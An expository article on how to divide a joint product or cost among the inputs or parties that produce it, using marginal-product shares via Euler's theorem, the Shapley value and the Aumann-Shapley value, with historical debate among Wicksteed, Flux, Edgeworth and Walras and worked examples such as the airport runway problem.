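# Dividing joint gains by marginal products: Euler's theorem, the Shapley value and the Aumann-Shapley value

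## The problem of dividing a joint product

The problem of dividing a joint product, studied in economics and game theory, is how to share an output or a cost among the people or inputs that together produce it. *Cost sharing*, a paper on pricing rules, describes the cost version as a common practical problem "with no obvious solution". Most proposed solutions base each share on a marginal contribution, which is the change in the total when one contributor gives a little more or withdraws altogether. However, these changes seldom add up to the total.

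Suppose two partners earn 100 together and nothing apart. If either leaves, the whole 100 is lost, so each has a marginal product of 100, and paying both in full would take 200. The payments would add up to 100 if the partners joined in some order and each received what they added on joining, which is nothing for the first and 100 for the second. But nothing in the partnership determines the order, and reversing it reverses the split.

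The mathematician Lloyd Shapley used a version of this case in which one player holds a left glove and another a right glove, a pair sells for $1, and single gloves are worthless. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he computed a solution of 50 cents each. Few people would object, since the players differ only in which hand their glove fits. The right split is less obvious when the parties supply different things in different amounts, and discussing that case requires a description of how output depends on inputs.

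### Production functions and marginal products

A production function gives the output from each combination of inputs. A simple one is f(x, y) = xy, where x and y are the quantities of two inputs. With 3 units of the first and 4 of the second, output is 12. Similarly, a cost function gives the cost of supplying each combination of quantities of goods or services.

The marginal product of an input is the partial derivative of output with respect to that input, or the rate at which output rises as that input increases slightly and the others stay fixed. For f = xy, the marginal product of x is y and the marginal product of y is x, so at the point (3, 4) they are 4 and 3. For a cost function, the same derivative is called marginal cost.

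Suppose each input now receives its quantity times its marginal product. The first gets 3 × 4 = 12 and the second gets 4 × 3 = 12. These are the marginal-product shares, and they come to 24 when there is only 12 to hand out. They fail the test of exhaustion, which requires the shares to add up to exactly the total. (Other names for exhaustion are adding up, efficiency and, where costs are concerned, cost recovery.)

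The overshoot occurs because output grows more than proportionally when both inputs grow together. Doubling them to (6, 8) quadruples output from 12 to 48. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its arguments by any positive number t multiplies its value by t^k, so f = xy is homogeneous of degree two. A production function of degree one has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. A degree above one means increasing returns, and a degree between zero and one means decreasing returns. By a theorem of Leonhard Euler, the marginal-product shares of a function of degree k add up to k times the total.

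*Euler's Theorem for Homogeneous Functions* (Border 2000) calls the Cobb-Douglas function the economists' favorite homogeneous function. A Cobb-Douglas function multiplies powers of the inputs together, and its degree is the sum of the exponents, so g(x, y) = x^(1/3) · y^(2/3) has degree one. With 27 units of the first input and 8 of the second, output is again 3 × 4 = 12, but this time the marginal products are 4/27 and 1, so the shares are 4 and 8, which add up to the whole output.

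Many functions are not homogeneous of any degree. Osborne, in *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, gives the example of x₁ + x₂². Doubling both inputs at (1, 0) doubles the function's value, which requires k = 1, but doubling them at (0, 1) quadruples it, which requires k = 2.

Shares can also add up to less than the total. If a telephone network costs 90 to set up and 1 for every call, ten calls cost 100. Charging each call its marginal cost of 1 brings in 10 and leaves 90 unpaid. According to the survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (2009), in 1978 Billera, Heath and Raanan first applied one of the rules introduced below, using it to set telephone billing rates.

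Here, "homogeneous" describes only functions. In the cost-sharing literature, "homogeneous goods" are goods whose cost depends only on the sum of their quantities, and Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, state two of their four axioms in terms of such goods. "Interchangeable goods" is a safer name, since the two properties have little to do with each other. Calls by different users of the imaginary network are interchangeable, because only the number of calls affects the cost. But the network's cost function is not homogeneous. Doubling the calls from 10 to 20 multiplies the cost by 1.1, while doubling them from 20 to 40 multiplies it by about 1.18. The function xy is homogeneous, but its two inputs are not interchangeable.

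### Cooperative games and marginal contributions

Each of the two partners was either in the business or out of it, so neither could take part slightly more or less. Game theorists describe such situations with a cooperative game, which lists what every group of parties could produce, or would have to pay, on its own. The parties are called players, any group of them is a coalition, and the coalition of everyone is the grand coalition. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, defines the worth v(S) of a coalition S as the amount it can secure. In the partners' game, each partner alone has a worth of 0 and the pair has a worth of 100.

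This format leaves out a good deal, and it assumes that money moves freely between players and that outsiders cannot alter what a coalition achieves. The list also grows fast. The economist Martin Shubik pointed out that with twenty players it has 1,048,576 entries, counting the empty coalition. But Shubik (1984) argued in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs* that the format is far more compact than a full account of moves and strategies.

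A player's marginal contribution is the change in a group's total when that whole player joins or leaves. It depends on the group, so the same partner contributes 0 when joining nobody and 100 when joining the other partner.

Shubik suggested that the list of worths can be viewed as a production function "with values defined only on sets of resources". Suppose one person owns all of the first input and another owns all of the second. Under both f = xy at (3, 4) and the Cobb-Douglas function at (27, 8), each owner alone produces nothing and the two together produce 12. The two technologies have quite different marginal products but yield the same game, so any rule that depends only on the game must divide the 12 the same way in both cases.

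This is why marginal products should be distinguished from marginal contributions. A marginal product is the rate at which output rises per unit of a divisible input, at a particular scale of production. A marginal contribution is the total amount of output that a whole party adds. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the second input has a marginal product of 1. Removing the last of its 8 units lowers output from 12 to about 10.98, a drop close to the 1 unit implied by the rate. Removing all 8 lowers output by 12 rather than 8, because the earlier units raised output more than the later ones did. Under f = xy, the difference is easy to miss because output rises linearly with each input, so the two calculations agree. Multiplying 4 units by a rate of 3 gives 12, and withdrawing all 4 units also lowers output by 12.

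### The core

One test of a division is whether any coalition could get more on its own. The core is the set of divisions under which none could. This rules out very little for the two partners. Neither can earn anything alone, so every split of the 100 that gives neither a negative amount is in the core, including 100 to one and 0 to the other.

If a third player brings a second right-hand glove to Shapley's market, the core shrinks to a single division, in which the left-glove holder gets the whole dollar. The left-glove holder can make a dollar with either of the others, so if one right-glove holder received even a few cents, the other two players would get less than they could make as a pair. The Shapley value is less extreme, giving about 67 cents to the left-glove holder and 17 cents to each of the other two.

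In some games the core is empty. In Serrano's example, any two of three players form a majority and can take a prize of 1. For an allocation to be in the core, each pair must therefore receive at least 1 in total. Adding these three requirements counts every player twice, so the three players together would need at least 1.5, but the prize is only 1.

For costs, the inequality is reversed, so no coalition should pay more than it would alone. If two users of the telephone network make five calls each, either would pay 95 alone, but together they pay 100. Every division of the 100 that charges neither user more than 95 is in the core.

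Serrano treats the core mainly as a prediction of how free bargaining among groups will end, and the Shapley value as a recommendation about what is fair, though he says this oversimplifies. The distinction helps explain why someone might accept a division outside the core or reject one inside it.

### Three answers

The three best-known ways of dividing a total at the margin are these.

- Marginal-product shares give each input its quantity times its marginal product at the actual scale of production.
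- The Shapley value gives each party its marginal contribution, averaged over all orders in which the parties could join.
- The Aumann-Shapley value gives each input its quantity times its marginal product, averaged as production grows in fixed proportions from zero to the actual quantities.

The Shapley value is called the Shapley-Shubik rule when its players are the whole quantities in a production or cost function. The rule gives the following shares in the two running examples, with the first input's share listed first.

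| Production function | Output | Marginal-product shares | Shapley-Shubik rule | Aumann-Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy at (3, 4) | 12 | 12 and 12 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| x^(1/3) · y^(2/3) at (27, 8) | 12 | 4 and 8 | 6 and 6 | 4 and 8 |

For the function xy, the two averaging rules, Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik, give the same shares, while the marginal-product shares add up to more than the total output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that the two rules agree for one family of functions, which includes xy, and for no others. For the Cobb-Douglas function, the Aumann-Shapley value matches the marginal-product shares, but the Shapley-Shubik rule gives different ones.

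Banks face the same choice when they divide a capital requirement among their trades. In banking, marginal-product shares are called the Euler allocation, and *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (2025) treats them as the special case of the Aumann-Shapley value for risk measures of degree one. *RiskTrace* (2026) describes the Shapley version as treating trades as players and computing the capital for every sub-book (any subset of the portfolio's trades).

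The choice of rule can greatly change each person's share. Shapley imagined a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who own only their labor. Say there are two peasants, and the crop is worth 60 if one of them works and 100 if both do. The second peasant adds 40, so a competitive wage, equal to the marginal product of labor at full employment, pays each peasant 40 and leaves the landlord 20. The Shapley value gives each peasant about 23 and the landlord about 53. If the crop is instead worth 95 with one peasant and 100 with two, the competitive wage falls to 5, while the Shapley value gives each peasant 17.5. As Shapley observed, the competitive wage may be greater or less than a peasant's Shapley value, depending on the shape of the production curve.

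Supporters of the three rules disagree about who counts as a claimant. If the two peasants merged into a single party, that party and the landlord would each be indispensable, and the Shapley value would give each 50 of the 100. As separate players, the peasants get about 47 between them in the first version of the story. *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method* (2005) instead divides the players more finely, and obtains Aumann-Shapley prices from the Shapley value by treating every unit of every good as a distinct player. Much of the difference between the Shapley and Aumann-Shapley rules is therefore whether they count owners or units.

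Accountants and economists also disagree about whether shares must add up to the total. Shubik described accountants as wanting the books to balance with all costs allocated, and an economist trained in marginal analysis as likely to wonder why anyone would assign overheads at all. On the imaginary telephone network, that economist would charge 1 per call and look elsewhere for the remaining 90. Shubik replied that the objection has force only if someone can show a better alternative that would work in practice.

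The oldest dispute is over what a marginal-product share means. John Bates Clark, an American economist who helped to found the marginal productivity theory of wages and rents, wrote in 1899 that a natural law, working without friction, would give every agent of production "the amount of wealth which that agent creates". *The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution* pairs this with a 1955 remark by the economist Fritz Machlup, who asked readers to "forget or disregard" what Clark had written about marginal productivity. Clark's claim cannot hold for every technology. If f = xy and output is 12, each input's marginal-product share is also 12, but the two inputs cannot each have created the whole output.

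## Paying each input its marginal product

Another argument for marginal-product shares starts from bargaining and does not require Clark's claim that each input created what it receives. The owner of an input can threaten to withdraw some of it, and an employer will pay up to a unit's marginal product to keep that unit. Philip Wicksteed built a general theory of wages, rent and interest on this idea in *An Essay on the Co-ordination of the Laws of Distribution* (1894).

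A firm with L units of labor and K units of capital produces f(L, K) = L^(3/4) · K^(1/4). With 16 units of each, it produces 8 · 2 = 16. Losing one unit of labor would lower output by about 0.756, and gaining one would raise it by about 0.744. The employer would therefore gain by dismissing a unit if the wage, measured in output, were above 0.756, and by hiring one if it were below 0.744. As the amount of labor hired or dismissed shrinks, both limits, measured per unit of labor, approach the marginal product, 0.75. All units receive the same rate because they are identical and any of them could be the one to leave.

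In *The Theory of Distribution*, Edgeworth (1904) derived the same condition from profit maximization. A firm that sells at price p and buys quantities xᵢ of its inputs at prices wᵢ earns a profit of p · f(x) minus the sum of wᵢxᵢ. At the most profitable quantities, a little more of any input leaves profit unchanged, so p · fᵢ = wᵢ, where fᵢ is the marginal product of input i.

Wicksteed thought the rule applied to anything a firm could use a little more or less of. His examples include land, pickaxes and even a committee member who cannot manage anything but whose name strengthens the firm. This breadth was much of the rule's appeal, because earlier economists had given each input its own law. They derived rent from the fertility of land, for instance, and interest from how people value the future against the present. Shares explained in different terms are hard to add together. Some of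 the laws were also circular. The economist Francis Walker explained wages as what remains after rent and other charges, while the usual theory explained rent as what remains after wages and other charges. Wicksteed pointed out that these are two arrangements of a single equation, which cannot determine two unknowns.

Once every input has a share of the same form, it makes sense to ask whether the shares add up to the product.

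### Euler's theorem and its converse

In the example, the payments add up to total output. The marginal product of labor is (3/4)(K/L)^(1/4) and that of capital is (1/4)(L/K)^(3/4). With 16 units of each, these are 3/4 and 1/4, so labor receives 12 and capital receives 4, which add up to the output of 16. The payments also add up to output when the quantities differ. If labor doubles to 32 while capital stays at 16, output rises to about 26.9. Labor's marginal product falls to about 0.63 and capital's rises to about 0.42, so labor receives about 20.2 and capital about 6.7, which together equal the new output.

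Euler's theorem explains why. Let f be a differentiable function of n inputs, with x standing for the whole list of quantities, and suppose f is homogeneous of degree k:

f(tx) = t^k · f(x) for every t > 0.

Differentiate both sides with respect to t. On the left, a small rise in t increases each input i at the rate xᵢ, and each extra unit of it adds fᵢ(tx) to output. Therefore

x₁f₁(tx) + … + xₙfₙ(tx) = k · t^(k−1) · f(x).

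Setting t = 1 gives

x₁f₁(x) + … + xₙfₙ(x) = k · f(x).

The left side is the sum of the marginal-product shares, so the shares add up to k times output.

The converse also holds. Suppose the last equation is true at every point where the inputs are positive. Fix x and define h(t) = t^(−k) · f(tx). Its derivative is

h′(t) = t^(−k−1) · [tx₁f₁(tx) + … + txₙfₙ(tx) − k · f(tx)].

The bracket is zero by the equation applied at the point tx. So h is constant, and h(t) = h(1) = f(x), which means f(tx) = t^k · f(x). In particular, if the shares exhaust output at every combination of inputs, the function must have constant returns to scale.

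Differentiating f(tx) = t^k · f(x) with respect to xᵢ instead of t gives t · fᵢ(tx) = t^k · fᵢ(x), or

fᵢ(tx) = t^(k−1) · fᵢ(x).

When k = 1, the exponent of t is zero, so marginal products do not change with scale. A firm with 32 units of labor and 32 of capital has the same marginal products, 3/4 and 1/4, as one with 16 of each, and its shares are twice as large.

The table compares three Cobb-Douglas functions of different degrees, each with 16 units of labor and 16 of capital.

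| Production function | Degree | Output | Labor's share | Capital's share | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L^(1/2) · K^(1/4) | 3/4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| L^(3/4) · K^(1/4) | 1 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| L^(3/4) · K^(1/2) | 5/4 | 32 | 24 | 16 | −8 |

The payments add up to less than the output under decreasing returns, so the rule leaves some of the output unassigned. Under increasing returns they exceed the output by 8, and the difference would have to come from outside the two inputs.

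The scale elasticity at a point is the percentage by which output rises when every input rises by one percent, and it can be defined even for a function with no single degree. It equals the sum of the marginal-product shares divided by output, so the shares add up to output at any point where the scale elasticity is one, whatever its value elsewhere. Much of the dispute that followed Wicksteed's essay concerned whether economists needed to assume constant returns everywhere or only at the scale where firms operate.

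### From Clark's claim to Flux's proof

Classical economists knew they could calculate a marginal product for any input, but they saw no reason why payments equal to those marginal products should add up to total output. According to *The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution*, Clark asserted around 1890 that the payments would add up, but offered only a loose verbal argument. Wicksteed then set out to prove Clark's claim.

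His proof starts from the usual theory of rent, in which land is one input and everything else forms a second, which he called capital-plus-labor. Let c be the amount of capital-plus-labor on each unit of land, and F(c) the product per unit of land. Each unit of capital-plus-labor receives its marginal product, F′(c), and the landlord keeps the rest. Rent per unit of land is therefore

F(c) − c · F′(c).

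This is a residual. Wicksteed wanted to show that it is also the marginal product of land. To do so, he looked at the same farm from the other side, holding capital-plus-labor fixed and varying the land. If l = 1/c is the land available to each unit of capital-plus-labor, the product per unit of capital-plus-labor is Φ(l) = l · F(1/l). Its derivative is

Φ′(l) = F(1/l) − (1/l) · F′(1/l) = F(c) − c · F′(c).

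Φ′(l) is the gain per unit of added land, so the residual equals land's marginal product. In the running example, with capital in place of land, each unit of capital is used with one unit of labor, and together they produce 1. Labor receives 3/4, and the remaining 1/4 equals capital's marginal product.

Writing F and Φ as functions of a ratio alone assumes constant returns, meaning that a square mile cultivated like an acre gives the same product per acre. Wicksteed stated this assumption openly. His version of the argument took eight pages and four linked curves. In *Jevons's One Great Disciple*, Flatau found from archives at the London School of Economics that an assistant, John Bridge, had done much of the mathematical work. The papers contain no sign that Wicksteed knew he could have used Euler's theorem. In May 1894 he wrote to the mathematician Karl Pearson that ignorance of his tools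 had probably led him into "wasteful and futile methods".

The economist Alfred Flux confirmed this within weeks in his *Review of Philip H. Wicksteed's Essay on the Co-ordination of the Laws*, published in the June 1894 issue of the *Economic Journal*. He condensed the argument about land to about a page, then gave a much shorter proof for any number of inputs. If multiplying every input by the same number multiplies the product by that number, the production function is homogeneous of degree one, and the result follows immediately from Euler's equation. Flux saw no need to prove "a relation so well known as this". He still thought Wicksteed's essay was important, chiefly because it drew attention to the question. Lee's *The product exhaustion theorem* (2010) likewise credits Wicksteed with an early mathematical statement and Flux with the link to Euler.

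Wicksteed had concluded that there is no surplus, since marginal payments account for the whole product. Flux replied that the formula for rent as a surplus remains true even though it can be written in another form. He thought it still useful to treat land as fixed and rent as what is left after the other inputs are paid, because the supply of land, unlike that of most inputs, can hardly change however high its marginal product rises.

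### Whether returns are constant

The theorem applies to a firm or an economy only if its production has constant returns. Wicksteed noted that exactly repeating the physical conditions that produced a quantity of wheat will produce the same quantity again, so doubling everything doubles the crop. He called this a truism of no economic significance, because a firm's owners divide the value of its sales rather than its physical output.

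Sales depend on customers as well as on inputs. Suppose a one percent increase in the total quantity on the market lowers the price by half a percent. A monopolist who increases every input by one percent sells one percent more at a price half a percent lower, so revenue rises by only about half a percent. If each input received what it adds to revenue, the payments would use up only about half of the revenue. For a firm with one hundredth of the market, the same expansion lowers the price by 0.005 percent, and the payments come to 99.5 percent of revenue. Wicksteed did this calculation in symbols and concluded that constant returns in money terms are never exactly correct but are close enough under ordinary competition, though he did not claim this for industries "concentrated in a few hands".

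He also gave a much shorter argument for exhaustion than his eight-page proof. Suppose that increasing every input by a small proportion n raises the product P by nP. This gain is also the sum of the gains from the separate inputs, which is n times the sum of xᵢfᵢ. Dividing by n shows that P equals the sum of the shares. This is Euler's theorem at a single point, and it requires only that the scale elasticity be one there. Flux, too, had suggested limiting the change of scale to multiples near one, to stay closer to actual conditions.

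A few pages later, however, Wicksteed called his law "perfectly general" and wrote that it would hold equally on Robinson Crusoe's island, in a religious commune and in a village ruled by custom. None of these has the competition he had just relied on. Edgeworth mocked the passage, writing that an ancient sage had said justice is a perfect cube, and "rational conduct is a homogeneous function, adds the modern savant".

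Edgeworth's joke reflected a different account of why inputs receive their marginal products. In his account, employers adjust the quantities they hire until each marginal product matches a market price, whatever the form of the production function. He also doubted that the rule covered the employer. He imagined employers who hire assistants to hunt seals. An assistant sells units of service at a market rate, but the employer sells no such units, so nothing makes the employer's income equal hours worked multiplied by the marginal product of an hour. Edgeworth allowed that the rule might hold approximately, since an independent employer probably earns about as much as a salaried manager of similar ability.

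Vilfredo Pareto objected that firms cannot vary everything at once. Kawamata (2009), in *Axiomatic Interpretation in the History of Economics*, writes that Pareto's production functions had some fixed inputs and some variable ones, and so could not have degree one. If the firm in the example cannot change its 16 units of capital, its output is 2 · L^(3/4), which has degree 3/4 in labor alone. Paying labor its marginal product uses 12 of the 16 units of output and leaves 4. Kawamata answers that the payments exhaust output in the long run, when firms can vary every input. The remaining 4 is then the payment for capital's marginal product.

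Pareto also pointed out that firms must use some inputs in fixed proportions, a problem that remains even with constant returns. Suppose each unit of output needs exactly one unit of labor and one of capital. With 16 units of each, losing a unit of either input reduces output by 1, while gaining a unit of either adds nothing. The production function has no derivative at that point, so neither input has a marginal product, and Euler's theorem gives no shares.

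*The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution* notes that fixed proportions still determine input prices if there are at least as many production processes as inputs and every product sells at cost. Say the product just described sells for 1, and another, which needs two units of labor and one of capital, sells for 1.75. Both products sell at cost only if labor is paid 0.75 per unit and capital 0.25. These prices are also the inputs' marginal products for the two industries together. With one more unit of labor, the economy can make one more of the second product and one fewer of the first, a gain of 0.75.

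The English economist J. A. Hobson raised a related objection about large units. In an example from the Austrian economist Friedrich von Wieser, three units of an input yield 10 together, but any two yield only 6. Losing one unit reduces output by 4, so paying each unit 4 would take 12, more than the 10 available. Edgeworth answered that the calculation requires the smallest possible increments, and compared Hobson to someone who writes x where a mathematician had written dx. Edgeworth's reply works when the input is divisible. In the Cobb-Douglas example, paying every unit what output would lose without it takes 16.19 rather than 16, and the excess shrinks as the units get smaller. The reply does not help when the unit is a person or a large machine. Wicksteed had acknowledged this problem, citing an enormous engine and a year of a first-class businessman's work.

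### What Wicksteed withdrew

Wicksteed later retreated under criticism from Pareto and Edgeworth, and readers have disagreed about how far. According to the economist Lionel Robbins's 1932 foreword to the essay, Wicksteed inserted a footnote to the sixth section, where he had defended constant returns and drawn his general conclusion, in every copy he circulated. It referred readers to his later book for his mature views on distribution, "in complete dissociation from the hypothesis" that multiplying the inputs by m multiplies the product by m. Robbins rejected the suggestion, made by some people, that Wicksteed had withdrawn the proposition that marginal payments exhaust the product.

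Robbins's account a year later sounds more drastic. In his introduction to the 1933 edition of Wicksteed's *The Common Sense of Political Economy*, he wrote that Wicksteed had called his demonstration a premature synthesis and announced in 1910 that it was finally withdrawn. But the two accounts are compatible if "demonstration" means the route through constant returns. The dictionary entry *Wicksteed, Philip Henry (1844–1927)* (2020) also limits the apparent withdrawal to the sixth section. The long proof in the fifth section remains valid because it shows only what follows if returns are constant.

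Robbins thought Wicksteed had kept the general theory of marginal productivity, and cited a 1905 lecture syllabus that still used the essay's formula. The lectures came after the criticisms but before 1906, when Wicksteed, in a review of Pareto, first appeared to withdraw the section, so they cannot show what he believed afterwards. Robbins had better evidence in the 1910 book, where he found that the theory of distribution did not differ very noticeably from the essay's.

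### The zero-profit reply

The French economist Léon Walras, a founder of general equilibrium theory, argued that competition would make the payments add up to total output even if production functions were not homogeneous. In Kawamata's reconstruction, the argument combines two conditions. First, firms that maximize profit at given prices pay each input wᵢ = p · fᵢ. Second, if competition has removed all profit, revenue equals cost, so p · f is the sum of wᵢxᵢ. Replacing wᵢ with p · fᵢ and dividing by p makes f equal to the sum of xᵢfᵢ.

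Walras's derivation of the marginal-product condition was faulty, and the Italian economist Enrico Barone repaired it. Barone sent the *Economic Journal* a review arguing that Walras's theorem was more general than Wicksteed's. Edgeworth, the editor, rejected the review, and Walras accused Wicksteed in print of feigning ignorance of his predecessors.

The algebra is simple once profit is zero, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that competition makes it zero. Clark defended this claim in 1899 by observing that profits in every industry would be "an universal invitation to capitalists to become entrepreneurs". They would bid against each other for labor and capital until wages and interest had absorbed the profit.

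The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell framed the argument as a choice between owning a firm and working for one. In the earlier table's example of decreasing returns, output is 8 and workers receive 4 as employees. If they own the firm and pay capital its 2, they keep 6. Capitalists would also prefer to be owners, so both groups set up firms and bid up the prices of inputs. Under increasing returns, with an output of 32, workers would receive 24 as employees but only 16 as owners, and nobody wants to own the firm. Both groups are indifferent between the two roles only under constant returns.

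Wicksell also noted that a firm can have increasing returns while it is small and decreasing returns when it is large. Its average cost first falls and then rises, and its scale elasticity is one where average cost is lowest. For example, a firm might produce output of 32z²/(256 + z²), where z = L^(3/4) · K^(1/4), L is labor and K is capital. If labor costs 0.75 a unit and capital 0.25, the cheapest way to produce any given output is to use equal amounts of the two.

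| Units of each input | Output | Labor's share | Capital's share | Sum of shares | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.4 | 7.68 | 2.56 | 10.24 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| 32 | 25.6 | 7.68 | 2.56 | 10.24 | 1.25 |

If the product sells for more than 1, a firm can make a profit and others will enter. If it sells for less, no firm can cover its costs. At a price of 1, each operating firm uses 16 units of each input and pays its inputs exactly the value of its output, although the production function is not homogeneous of any degree.

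This answers the objection that exhaustion requires constant returns at every scale. It also improves on that assumption in one respect, because a competitive firm with constant returns everywhere has no definite size. If price equals unit cost, the firm breaks even at any output, and if price is slightly higher, it can always increase its profit by expanding. John Hicks took up the problem in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), and Robbins reported that Hicks needed only a "very trifling modification" to make Wicksteed's theorem watertight.

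With this modification, the theorem holds only if a competitive equilibrium exists. Suppose that at a price of 1 buyers want 24 units, and that one firm of the efficient size makes too little and two make too much. A higher price would attract unlimited entry, and at a lower one every firm would close, so no price equates supply and demand. If buyers instead want 16,008 units, a thousand firms come within a twentieth of one percent of meeting the demand. The reply is thus a good approximation where the efficient firm is small relative to its market. Kawamata observes that Walras thought he had proved that an equilibrium exists by counting as many equations as unknowns, which does not prove it.

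If returns increase at every scale, average cost has no lowest point. The largest firm can always undersell the others, so the industry ends up with only a few firms, a case Wicksteed had excluded.

Decreasing returns at every scale cause the opposite problem. With 16 units of each input, the function L^(1/2) · K^(1/4) gives 8, but two separate firms with 8 units of each would together produce about 9.5, and four smaller firms would produce still more. In practice, something the function leaves out, such as the owner's attention, usually stops firms from splitting forever. An economist can add this as a third input E by defining F(L, K, E) = E · f(L/E, K/E), which has degree one and equals f when E = 1. The marginal product of E at that point is f − L · f_L − K · f_K, where f_L and f_K are the marginal products of labor and capital. In this case it is 8 − 4 − 2 = 2, which equals the amount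 left over after paying labor and capital their marginal products.

Wicksteed treated a business speculator's gains in much this way, attributing them partly to a special ability whose share could be negative. But the method works for every function, so balancing the accounts this way is no evidence that returns are constant. Under increasing returns, for example, it would assign the missing 8 to an input with a marginal product of −8. Edgeworth's objection also applies again, because owners do not sell their attention by the unit, and there is no market price to check the figure against.

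The zero-profit reply also does not help people who must divide a product without rival firms, whether on Crusoe's island or in a partnership with a technology of its own, because no one enters to push them toward the right scale. If they have 8 units of each input in the last table, the marginal-product shares add up to 10.24, but output is only 6.4.

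## Averaging over every order of joining

The Shapley value gives each party its marginal contribution averaged over all orders of joining. These shares add up to the total at any scale and with any technology, so people can use this method even when no rival firms push them toward constant returns.

Suppose three airlines share a runway. Airline A flies small planes and needs a runway costing 6, B needs one costing 12, and C needs one costing 18. A runway long enough for one plane also serves any smaller plane, so serving a group costs as much as the longest runway any member needs. Serving all three costs 18. Thomson (2014), in *Cost allocation and airport problems*, surveys the work on how to divide this cost and notes that ranchers along an irrigation ditch and businesses that need a building lit until different hours face the same problem.

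Charging each airline its marginal contribution to the full cost recovers only a third of the money. Without A, or without B, the runway would still cost 18, so neither pays anything. Without C it would cost 12, so C pays 6. No airline pays for the first stretch of runway because all three need it, so removing any one of them would not save its cost.

If the airlines instead join in some order, the first pays for the runway it needs and each later one pays for any extension it needs. The charges always total 18, since each extension begins where the existing runway ends. Each airline's Shapley value is its average charge over all six orders.

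| Order of joining | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Average | 2 | 5 | 11 |

### The formula and its weights

Ten players can join in 3,628,800 orders, but many of these give a player the same marginal contribution, which depends on who has already joined and not on the sequence in which they came. Suppose there are n players and the s members of a coalition S are the ones who join before player i. They can do so in s! sequences, and the n − s − 1 players who come after i can follow in (n − s − 1)! sequences. So S precedes i in s!(n − s − 1)! of the n! orders, and the Shapley value of player i is

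φᵢ(v) = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not include i, and v(S) is the worth of S or, for the runway, its cost.

With three players, the weight is 1/3 for joining first, 1/6 for joining second after each of the other two players, and 1/3 for joining last. Airline B adds 12 when it joins first, 6 when it joins after only A, and nothing whenever C has already joined. Its charge is therefore 12/3 + 6/6 = 5.

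The weights differ because player i is equally likely to join in any position. Each possible number of predecessors therefore has probability 1/n, which is split equally among the coalitions of that size. If every coalition had the same weight instead, the airlines would pay 1.5, 4.5 and 10.5, a total of 16.5.

A shortcut works for the runway. In any order, the first airline to arrive that needs a stretch pays for all of it. The airlines that need it are equally likely to be first, so on average they split its cost equally. All three share the first stretch at 2 each, B and C share the second at 3 each, and C pays 6 for the last, so the totals for A, B and C are again 2, 5 and 11.

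Thomson writes that people often think of this stretch-by-stretch rule on their own when they first see the problem, and that it has been used in practice for many years. Baker and Associates discussed it in 1965. In 1973, Littlechild and Owen showed in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* that a simple rule already proposed for airport landing charges gives exactly the Shapley value.

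### Shapley's axioms

In 1953, Shapley derived the value from conditions that any division should meet:

- Exhaustion: the shares add up to the worth of the grand coalition.
- Symmetry: relabeling the players does not affect what each receives, so players who make the same contributions receive the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Additivity: if every coalition's worth in one game is the sum of its worths in two others, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in those two.

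The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* lists three axioms, as Shapley did, because the first combines exhaustion with the null-player condition.

To see why only one rule meets all four conditions, take a game in which any coalition that includes all of a fixed group T is worth d and every other coalition is worth nothing. The first three conditions determine every player's share in such a game. Players outside T add nothing, so they receive nothing. The members of T make identical contributions, so they receive equal shares. Exhaustion requires these shares to add up to d, so each member receives d divided by the number of members.

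Every other game can be written as a sum of such games in exactly one way. Casajus and Huettner (2017), in *Resolution of Solutions and the Multilinear Extension of Cooperative Games*, calculate the amount d(T) that belongs to a group T, called its Harsanyi dividend, as v(T) minus the dividends of all smaller groups inside T. By additivity, each player must receive an equal share of the dividend of every group the player belongs to. The average over orders meets all four conditions, so it is the only rule that does.

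On the runway, the single airlines have dividends of 6, 12 and 18, the costs of three separate runways. A shared runway for A and B costs 12 instead of 18, so their dividend is −6, the saving from sharing. The dividend is also −6 for A and C, and −12 for B and C. These six dividends add up to 12, but the actual cost for all three airlines is 18. The pairs' dividends therefore overstate the savings by 6, and the group of three has a dividend of +6. Splitting each dividend equally among its members gives A a charge of 6 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 2, B a charge of 12 − 3 − 6 + 2 = 5, and C a charge of 18 − 3 − 6 + 2 = 11.

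All four conditions are necessary, since dropping any one of them would allow other rules, and the table gives an example for each. One example is the nucleolus, which makes the smallest saving that any coalition gets from the joint project as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, traces how each condition narrows the choice of rules.

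| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | 5 | 11 | None |
| Equal weight on every coalition | 1.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 | Exhaustion |
| One fixed order (C, B, A) | 0 | 0 | 18 | Symmetry |
| Equal split | 6 | 6 | 6 | Null player |
| Nucleolus | 3 | 4.5 | 10.5 | Additivity |

The equal split breaks the null-player condition because it would also charge an airline that needed no runway at all.

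### Young's theorem

Additivity is the hardest of the four conditions to defend, and the economist H. Peyton Young proved in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982) that it can be replaced. Young kept exhaustion and symmetry and required that a player's share depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. A player who adds as much to each coalition in one game as in another must then receive the same share in both games. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets these three conditions.

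The runway shows how they determine the charges. Airline A adds 6 to the cost if it joins first and nothing if it joins later. It would add the same amounts if all three airlines needed only the short runway costing 6, so it must pay the same in both cases. In the second case the airlines make identical contributions, so each must pay 2. Airline A therefore pays 2 for the actual runway too.

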